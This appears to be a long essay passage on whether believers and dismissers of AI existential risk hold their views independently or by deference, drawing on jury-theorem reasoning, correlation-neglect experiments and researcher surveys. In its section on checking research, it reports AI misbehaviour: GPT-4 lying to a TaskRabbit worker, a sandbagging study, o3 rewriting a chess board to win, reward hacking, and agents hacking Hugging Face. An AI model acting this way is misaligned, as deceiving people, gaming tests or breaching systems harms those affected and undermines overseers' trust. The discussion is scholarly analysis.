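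Estlund shows that voters who listen to the same opinion leader can still be independent, as the theorem requires, which many writers had assumed was impossible. Independence here means that learning that one voter is right does not change the chance that another is right. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time. Two voters, who would each be right 55% of the time if they listened to him less, side with him in 60% of cases and are each right in 60%. Both are right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), as two independent voters would be, so deferring to the leader has made each of them more accurate without making them less independent.

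They manage this by following loosely, so that each is still right half the time when the leader is wrong. Voters who always follow a fallible leader are never independent of one another. Estlund says that followers must "add some wisdom" of their own, meaning a better than random sense of when to disagree. Suppose a voter sides with a newspaper in seven votes out of ten, and the newspaper is right 70% of the time. If he picks those seven at random, he will be right only 58% of the time, and his errors will tend to match those of the newspaper's other readers. To avoid that, he would have to choose his disagreements well enough to be right at least 70% of the time.

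Suppose that a vast crowd, rather than two voters, follows Estlund's leader just as loosely, and that its members have nothing else in common. Whenever he is right, a clear majority will be right too. Whenever he is wrong, the crowd splits almost evenly and the majority is right about half the time. Overall the majority is right 90% of the time, which is better than the leader's 80% but short of the near certainty expected under the jury theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) reach a similar conclusion using a revised jury theorem that drops the assumption of independence. They find that large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups.

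A group's agreement can still be good evidence when its members defer only mildly to someone well informed. If a survey found that most researchers had been influenced by LeCun, or most believers by Yudkowsky, an outsider could not tell from that alone whether to discount their views heavily or hardly at all.

### Hearing one opinion eleven times

Dependent opinions mislead only people who don't allow for the dependence. If the woman hears the fisherman's warning and then hears it again from ten people who repeat whatever he says, she should stay at 80%. If she treats all eleven as separate judgments, she multiplies the odds by 4 eleven times and gets about 4 million to 1. This mistake, called double counting, would make her just as sure if the warning were false.

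Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people treat estimates that share a source as if they were independent. Participants in Bonn estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, and earned more the closer they came. Four computers each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates, which in one round were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75.

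The other group saw the first computer's estimate of 12 directly. The other three estimates reached them through intermediaries, each of which averaged one of those estimates with the 12. These participants therefore saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The experimenters explained the procedure in detail and checked that the participants understood it. Anyone could undo the averaging. If 10.5 is halfway between 12 and another number, that number is 9. Both groups therefore had the same information, but a participant who took the four reports at face value would count the first computer's estimate several times and answer 9.88.

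In that round, the median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second, according to the Enke and Zimmermann (2013) working paper. The container held 10 items, so double counting happened to help. It put extra weight on the high estimate of 12, which offset the 0 that had pulled the average down to 7.75. Over ten rounds, however, double counting cost people money. In the main version of the experiment, with 47 people in each group, those who saw the overlapping estimates earned about a fifth less on average than those who saw the separate ones. Enke and Zimmermann also scored every participant on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.05 for people who saw the separate estimates and 0.68 for those who saw the overlapping ones. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference.

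The same bias appeared when participants traded assets whose value they had to estimate from such reports. Prices were too high when the repeated estimate was high and too low when it was low. But in a simpler version of the estimation task, the median participant made no such error. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that complexity is a large part of the problem, and that people can correct for overlap but often fail to notice that they need to.

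The participants in Bonn knew exactly who had talked to whom, and the correction took one line of arithmetic. A legislator who reads that hundreds of scientists signed a statement, or that most people in the field are unworried, isn't told who persuaded whom. The experiment did not involve expert opinion, and a skeptical legislator may discount agreement among experts more readily than a student discounts information from a computer. But the experiment gives little reason to hope that the public corrects for shared sources without help.

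### What a charge of deference has to show

Critics of either camp often start by pointing out that a believer learned the argument from Yudkowsky's essays, or that a dismisser picked up the view from a supervisor. By Goldman's test this is not enough, because nearly everyone first hears of an idea from somebody. The critic has to show that these people would have been about as likely to agree *if their source had been wrong*. That isn't true of someone who checked the argument or chose the source with care, even if the belief first came from that source.

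The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary, and so may simply count how many hold each view. Goldman replies in effect that an outsider cannot take independence for granted. Complete independence is an implausible starting assumption for AI researchers, who share conferences, textbooks and employers, and just as implausible for believers in AI risk, many of whom share funders and friends. But complete dependence is no better as a default, so a critic who wants to treat a group's views as merely those of its leaders needs evidence about its members, beyond the general truth that people influence one another.

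If the critic succeeds, the followers' agreement has a ratio of 1, so it counts neither for nor against the claim. If the group has several leaders who reached their views separately, each leader's view still counts as evidence.

The charge of following the herd helps one camp against the other only if it is less true of the camp that makes it. Suppose a dismisser proves that ρ is 0.3 among believers, so that 59 of them count as about three independent opinions. If ρ is also 0.3 among dismissers, thousands of them also count as about three. To benefit from the proof, the dismisser would have to examine both groups in the same way and find that dismissers are more independent.

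## The evidence that believers defer

The charge that believers in AI risk follow the herd depends on three claims: a few people worked out the case for AI risk, most later believers took it from them on trust, and too little independent checking has happened since to make up for that. All three must be true, so the charge fails if many people came to the same worry separately or tested the argument before accepting it.

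### Where the case came from

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo sorts people in the field into four waves. He lists eleven founders, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who created the field's first institutions and ideas before about 2015. A second wave, including Christiano, joined or supported them during the same years. A third arrived between about 2015 and 2020, after *Superintelligence* came out and OpenAI was founded, and a fourth has come since. Ngo, who puts himself in the third wave, says a surprising number of his most insightful conversations are still with people who were there from the start. He also warns his lists rest on gossip and vague impressions.

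Eleven founders are few sources for a whole field, but they disagreed with one another. Robin Hanson, an economist on the list, argued in 2008 against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden AI takeover, in a debate that fills a 741-page book. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, was publicly rather dismissive of the risk before he changed his mind and wrote about what he had got wrong.

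The basic worry is also much older than the field. Turing, Wiener and Good all wrote about it before Yudkowsky or Bostrom was born. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's warning that, as machines grow more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". The three were not fully independent, since Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published an essay on how people might survive the arrival of superhuman intelligence. One early contributor to the field recalls reading a Vinge novel in 1994 and starting to worry about an AI takeover, but going into cryptography, confident that smarter people would deal with the problem. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. He turned to safety only around 2000. Since the two readers drew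 opposite conclusions from Vinge, they were at least not copying him.

Some later believers also arrived by another route. Russell knows the work of Bostrom and of Yudkowsky's institute well, but differs from them on details and draws on a long career in AI. Another researcher, who has worked at OpenAI, took up AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and despite disliking the institute's approach. The researcher's background was in numerical algorithms, where every calculation contains some error. Many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas had to be repaired to make sense in that setting, but the repairs were not hard. Goldman would count this as useful agreement, because the researcher might well have found that the ideas could not be repaired.

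A few people built the modern field of AI risk and its detailed arguments, but others had the worry before them. Nobody has counted how many believers came to the worry without their influence.

### How later believers came to agree

One reply to Ngo's account describes how the later waves grew. About a dozen people who attended a single college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. The writer, one of the dozen, calls this social contagion or an information cascade. Ngo similarly says he needed a lot of "social proof" before he got involved.

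A dozen students at one college surely did not all discover the subject independently, but the same cluster would have formed if one of them had lent the others a good book and each had read it critically. A cascade would require some of them to have set aside doubts because their friends were convinced, and it is unclear from the reply whether any did.

In October 2022, survey organizers asked 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where believers discuss AI risk, to name in order the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had built a well-known forecasting model. These two answers tied, and each was at least twice as common as any other. Yudkowsky came in a middle group with Christiano, Karnofsky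 and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The overall picture was the same when first choices counted for more than third choices.

Yudkowsky did not come first, though he should have if believers simply repeated him. The leading names also disagreed with one another. One respondent remembered Cotra's forecast as 2040 or 2050, and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away. But the organizers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together, suspecting that they relied on similar assumptions, so the three may amount to little more than one source.

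The survey probably understates deference. Anyone could answer it, and people who had thought hard about timelines had more reason to. Forum users admire independent thinking, which made "myself" a flattering answer. One respondent later admitted to having perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view that rested mostly on confusion and beliefs picked up from people nearby. The survey also missed chains of deference. If someone named a friend who had got the forecast from Cotra, the answer counted only for the friend.

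One of the organizers had already suspected such chains. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that advertised the survey, raises the possibility that everything the community knows about timelines comes from the same ten or so people, while everyone treats everyone else's forecast as a separate judgment. This would be the double counting that Enke and Zimmermann found in Bonn. A commenter added that arguments can hide deference. Someone who hears a timeline forecast with a list of technical reasons may believe that the reasons persuaded them when the speaker's reputation did.

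In 2018, more than a dozen people told another commenter that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. A couple of those smart people had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The dozen or more opinions therefore amounted to one, but it came from a well-informed source, and the prediction came true about a year later.

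All of this evidence is about *when* powerful AI will arrive. People who borrow Cotra's date may still have thought carefully about whether such an AI would be dangerous, and the survey did not cover that.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Early in 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying, in effect, that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could at best "die with dignity". That June, Garfinkel replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He agreed that Yudkowsky's arguments deserve study and that the risk deserves very serious attention, but argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject.

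His evidence is six examples from Yudkowsky's record, two of which are failed forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three more are arguments that Yudkowsky held, in Garfinkel's view, with far too much confidence:

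- In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team with little computing power writing a program that would improve its own code and soon take over the world. Progress has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, whose importance Hanson thought he was underrating.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. The published arguments leaned heavily on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which many in the field later came to find less convincing.
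- In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about rational choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Rohin Shah and other safety researchers have since argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about real systems.

Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account. Garfinkel admits that he picked unflattering examples and that a full review would make the record look better. He also says Yudkowsky does not ask for deference and has often warned against too much of it.

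The post drew long and sometimes angry replies. One critic compared citing the oldest examples to digging up somebody's high school essays. Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and the forecast of 2008 or 2010 came with the words "only a guess". The same critic still expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, so he or she did not accept that the later examples were mistakes. Another commenter answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from one's record.

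Ngo objected instead that people who break new ground will make some bad predictions, and that those with clean records mostly have them because they never made a big claim. He thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky has been among the best few thinkers in the world at finding such ideas. Garfinkel replied that original thinking and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. By 2022 nearly everyone in the community took AI risk seriously, so they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

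Another participant pointed out that the difference has practical consequences. If AI is 99.99% certain to destroy humanity, preventing a pandemic that would have done the same helps in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it helps in more than half of futures. A donor who borrowed the first estimate would therefore abandon pandemic prevention that they would have funded using the second.

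Ngo also argued that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over a decade, and that this was better evidence of his judgment than anything on Garfinkel's list. That would be true if the members had checked his reasoning, but if they moved because they trusted him, their agreement is not independent evidence of his judgment.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not really shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's failures against his achievements, and that his main claim therefore needed more support than the post gave it. He also said he might drop the example about coherence arguments. He still believed that deference to Yudkowsky shapes many people's views. His best evidence was the reaction to the "dignity" essay, which had a large effect even though it contained no substantial new arguments. If readers became more worried without hearing a new reason, they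 were responding to Yudkowsky's worry. But nobody measured how many readers changed their estimates, and some may have reacted to the essay's bleakness without changing their minds about the risk.

Ngo said that a number of people rely too much on Yudkowsky's views, and another participant, who defended Yudkowsky's record at length, said the same. Since both his critics and his defenders say this, it is probably true of some believers.

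It also matters what people rely on Yudkowsky for. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, and called that "extremely high". A reader could accept all of Garfinkel's criticisms, stop deferring to Yudkowsky entirely, and still believe in AI risk.

### Who checks the work

Later believers may have taken the argument on trust, and critics say the field is too closed for careful checking to have made up for it since. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A close-knit group of like-minded donors pays for many of the programs that train new researchers. Much of the research appears first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers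 must earn the trust of existing members. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

In these researchers' defense, even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Mainstream machine learning researchers also post their papers before peer review, and so many reviewers were having ChatGPT do their reviews that a leading conference condemned the practice. Inside AI companies, pressure over what people publish can even favor those who dismiss the risk. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than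 for discussion of its downsides.

Closeness can also lead people to follow one another in choosing what to work on, without affecting what they think of the risk. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, is the attempt to explain an AI system's behavior from its inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. His organization published the one-sentence statement on extinction, so he is accusing fellow believers of following their leaders.

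A more detailed criticism comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI systems. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend, to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

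The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised such animals like their own children collected many similar stories. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He then recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and after he published, the field lost its funding.

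Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in the work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretation. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, is famously said to have hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher suggested using the site and did the browsing for the model. In a widely cited study of "sandbagging", where a model hides what it can do, the experimenters had instructed or trained the models to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

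The reviewers also point out that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community whose members have long argued that superhuman AI could arrive soon. These researchers are liable to see what they expect. As far as the reviewers could tell, none of the main papers had yet gone through formal peer review.

This is the strongest published evidence that checking has been weak, and it comes from people who know the experiments well. But it doesn't support dismissing the risk. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they think the danger deserves to be taken seriously, and they say the evidence doesn't justify a strong claim either way about whether current systems scheme. They accept some of the findings, including that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. They also praise the field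 for releasing its data and code, which lets outsiders repeat the experiments. They could not consider OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, because their paper dates from July 2025, a year before that incident.

Other parts of the case have had more checking. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Christiano co-wrote, turned the philosophers' worry into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted. Anyone who trains AI systems can look for this, whatever they think of Yudkowsky. Summerfield and colleagues cite a large literature of such failures. A believer who has seen one has first-order evidence for one step of the argument. The steps from there to human extinction still depend on reasoning that no experiment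 has settled.

Sociologists have studied the community from outside. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how its ideas develop and spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which builds on their work, emphasizes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks intellectual monoculture. It proposes that researchers document their methods and share their results publicly so that outsiders can challenge them.

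A prize can draw people into a subject because others have declared it important, and a forum can spread a mistake quickly. But both also attract criticism, and Garfinkel's attack on Yudkowsky appeared on such a forum. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and examine its rivals less closely, so their account can't show that believers depend on trust more than other researchers do.

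### Fifty-nine estimates of the risk

If believers copied their opinions from a leader, we might expect their estimates of the risk to cluster around the leader's. Respondents to a February 2026 survey estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, and 59 of them agreed to let the organizers publish their answers.

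| | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Lowest answer | 5% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% |
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Highest answer | 95% |

Most of these people did not adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty, though he may have influenced them in other ways. Only nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, and the most common answers were between 20% and 29%.

The spread is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because some of it comes from the wording of the question. People who agree about what will happen can give very different answers if they read the question differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely, and another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

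A statistical problem would remain even if they had all read it the same way. The surveyors with the stretched chain would also disagree slightly with one another, and their disagreement would reveal nothing about the error they share. Suppose that each of the 59 answers is an attempt to measure the probability that all the available evidence would support. The answers have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by about 3 points. If the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.2, the average is typically off by about 12 points, and if ρ is 0.5, by about 24. *All three cases would produce the same spread of answers.*

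The guest list also matters. One critic, commenting on the published results, complained that the meeting's organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central members of that group, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. He thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on such risks. Another commenter named five schools of thought that the meeting might have missed, including academic machine learning and Yudkowsky's own institute. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

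The organizers had already acknowledged in their report that a meeting about existential risk attracts people who worry about it. They doubted that the memos had much influence, since many guests probably answered before reading them. The memos more likely affected answers about priorities than answers about the size of the risk. Several popular memos urged more attention to the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that problem.

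Given that guest list, it isn't surprising that no estimate was below 5%. The survey shows that leading believers disagree widely about how large the risk is. It can't show whether they independently concluded that the risk is substantial, because almost everyone there would already have held that view.

### Believers who criticize their own deference

Believers have tried to make their deference visible. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people who haven't formed their own view should name the person they are following, and that anyone who asks for a forecast should also ask where it came from. An interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety researchers to describe their own model of what will happen and to defer to others as little as they could. One researcher who often publishes forecasts says he usually reports numbers close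 to his independent impression, so that other people do not follow opinions he had borrowed.

A norm is only useful if people follow it. A commenter on the post about timelines reported spending a year asking people whom they deferred to and mostly getting no answer.

The essay on graceful deference contains an admission of the kind the post asks for. In 2016 its author was working on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. When people asked why, he explained how the subject might help researchers understand and control advanced AI. He now wishes he had first said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. The explanation he gave was also true, but a listener who heard only that would have counted him as one more person who had independently judged the work important. He argues that if people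 named their sources, critics could answer those sources instead of an anonymous consensus.

Wei Dai, one of the eleven founders on Ngo's list, replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic decisions had looked like mistakes to him at the time, and that he had said so publicly. He argued that people who meant to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied those questions before choosing whom to follow. He asked whether they hadn't done so because of their youth, ordinary human nature, or the fact that Yudkowsky's institute paid some of them. The essay's author answered that youth and human nature had both played a part, but that being paid had made him feel *more* obliged to think for himself. He said that nobody can master every important question, and that between 2016 and 2019 he had urged dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer.

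These admissions are good evidence that some believers deferred, because people seldom invent stories that make them look less independent. But the admissions mostly concern strategy and timelines. To learn how many people believe in the risk itself on trust, someone would have to ask a broad sample of believers what first persuaded them, which objections they considered, and whether they would have changed their minds if the answers to those objections had been poor. Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 survey included these questions.

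## The evidence that dismissers defer

The charge against dismissers has the same three parts as the charge against believers: a few people supplied the dismissive view, most others accepted it on trust, and hardly anyone has checked it since. The charge also assumes that many machine learning researchers are dismissers. If they aren't, there is much less agreement to explain.

### What machine learning researchers think of the risk

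In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 of them did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports how likely these researchers thought outcomes as bad as human extinction were. Nearly all of them answered the first question below and one of the other three, assigned at random.

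| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that machines better than people at every task turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI causes this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

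Respondents would not give these answers if their field dismissed the risk. On each of the four questions, most gave a probability of at least 5%. On the first, 42% gave less, but that includes anyone who answered 2% or 3%, and a 3% chance of human extinction is not negligible.

The numbers are rough, though. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the researchers who estimated it gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for any route. The two groups' answers differed less than their medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of a group answers 10% or more. Just over half of one group did so, and just under half of the other.

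Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective. In all, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But they did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. Some of them may be dismissers in the weaker sense that they think the risk can wait.

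Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%). This looks dismissive, but the question did not specify whose concerns or which risks. A researcher thinking of popular fears about Terminator-style robots could choose "to a large extent" and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. The result may matter more for what researchers believe about their colleagues' views. In a department where half the staff complain that outsiders misunderstand AI, a new student could easily conclude that nobody there takes the risk seriously.

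*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict AI Impacts. In the summer of 2024, their team at University College London (UCL) ran the survey that asked researchers for their single greatest worry about AI. They analyzed 4,260 responses, and only 3.4% of the answers to this question named existential risk.

The two surveys are compatible because a person's greatest worry need not be their only one. No single worry dominated the UCL answers, where malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The 3.4% for extinction does not mean that the other 97% were unconcerned about it, any more than the 10.6% means that 89% were unconcerned about malicious use. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the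 eleven dangers listed, and the same pool of researchers still gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction.

The 3.4% also leaves out some answers that a believer might count. The UCL team separately counted worries about aligning AI with human values or controlling it (4.0%) and worries about human disempowerment (1.0%). The three add up to at most 8.4%, because one answer could carry several labels. Some of these people probably had ordinary failures in mind. By contrast, 5.1% worried most about hype, and such answers were much more common among researchers who did not think human-level AI was inevitable.

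*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the opposite mistake. It claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, but its evidence includes the 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, when the other 62% gave them a lower chance.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey, of 111 AI experts. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Of the experts, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. Dismissers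 therefore look like a large minority of researchers, with no sign of a dismissive consensus.

All these figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Tech Brew (2025) notes that the UCL team finished before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and promised the results soon, but apparently had not published them by November 2026. That month Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for researchers' opinion.

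### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Several researchers think that AI Impacts' questions made its respondents look more worried than they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 10% to such a question without being worried. This is a fair criticism of the first question in the table, but the other three do not include the assumption, and slightly more people answered them with at least 10%.

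Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters with special knowledge and hides how uncertain they are. Critics also point out that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from effective altruists.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined or stayed away because of their views on extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so hardly anyone quit in protest. About 15% of those invited took part. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6% for its own survey, counting everyone who started it, and analyzed answers from 4.3% of those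 invited.

A harder problem is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. In another study, some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Even so, a few of the researchers who answered 5% may be dismissers who picked a small-sounding number.

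Grace's best evidence against biased participation is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concerned researchers therefore did not push up the overall median by answering in greater numbers. But some people in this group could not remember ever thinking about the subject, and a probability from someone who has barely considered it is unlikely to rest on much first-order evidence. It could be a quick guess or a figure seen in the news. An outsider can learn from thousands of such answers that researchers do not rule out the risk, but can learn little about how large it is.

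### Etzioni's poll and the reply

The best-documented claim of a dismissive consensus is Etzioni's 2016 poll, which counted even Russell as unworried. The AAAI emailed 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf, and 80 replied anonymously, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). They answered one question, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence":

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
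| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

According to the subtitle of Etzioni's article, few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that he could equally have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, and that by his logic people should also ignore climate change. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the threat, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

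Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that his article had provided some. He also apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Nothing suggests that the 80 fellows copied one another. Only the 20 who answered "never" took a position that rules out a threat from superintelligence, and each replied privately. The poll was more likely to mislead its readers. A young researcher who saw the article would have read that the field's most honored members saw no threat, and could sensibly have become less worried, although the fellows had expressed no opinion on whether superintelligence was a threat. This is like telling the next grower in line about orders that the earlier growers never placed. How many researchers the article influenced is unknown.

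### How Ng's and LeCun's remarks spread

If dismissal of AI risk has famous sources, Ng and LeCun are the obvious candidates. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The line became one of the most quoted in the dispute, but opponents helped to spread it. Russell repeats it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to answer it. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. A count of quotations would not separate researchers who have done some checking, by weighing Russell's answer before citing Ng, from those who cite him because the line is funny.

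People have also repeated LeCun's views in shortened form. Field writes that LeCun thinks the probability of catastrophe is "effectively zero", and cites a 2023 post that the paper's bibliography labels "P(doom) < 1%". Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether LeCun meant one in 150 or one in a million. Gomez, the head of Cohere, agreed with LeCun this year that weak containment explained the summer's break-ins. LeCun is a famous colleague, but Gomez also builds such systems and could judge for himself.

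Ordinary researchers sometimes sound like the famous skeptics. One of Field's anonymous respondents wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", which is nearly what Etzioni had told the public about ten years earlier. The respondent may have taken the point from Etzioni, or may have noticed that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. Others complained that people imagine AI trying to eliminate humans "like many movies", much as Ng talks of science fiction, but the comparison with films is too common to have a single source.

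The timing also suggests that dismissal didn't start with these men, since the AAAI panel of 2009 was skeptical before either was known for an opinion on AI risk. They may have made the view more respectable, and they gave it memorable phrases, but many of their colleagues already held it.

### Testimony about silence and deference

The most direct evidence that anyone took the dismissal of AI risk on trust is Krueger's own admission in *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist. Krueger recalls knowing the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, and adds, "But I also figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried." After ten years in the field, Krueger thinks the main reasons are cultural and historical. By 2012, several rounds of failed hype had led most researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating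 human intelligence, and to work on narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers called them ignorant, although the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

Krueger was in much the same position as the third grower, who sets her own test aside because the neighbors seem to know better. If Krueger is right about the other researchers, many of them had never examined the question themselves. Deference was not Krueger's only reason, though, because Krueger also doubted at the time that human-level AI would arrive within a lifetime. Krueger is a reliable witness to one researcher's reasons, but the account of everyone else's is a judgment by someone who now disagrees with them.

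Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argued in 2022 that silence keeps such misunderstandings going. In his view, a machine learning researcher who becomes worried seldom tells colleagues, because the subject sounds weird and they may take it as an attack on their field. Researchers avoid the subject by arguing over the term "AGI", or by saying that the large effects will come "someday" without naming a year. Bensinger did not think money was the main reason, since researchers could talk far more about the risk without coming close to losing their jobs.

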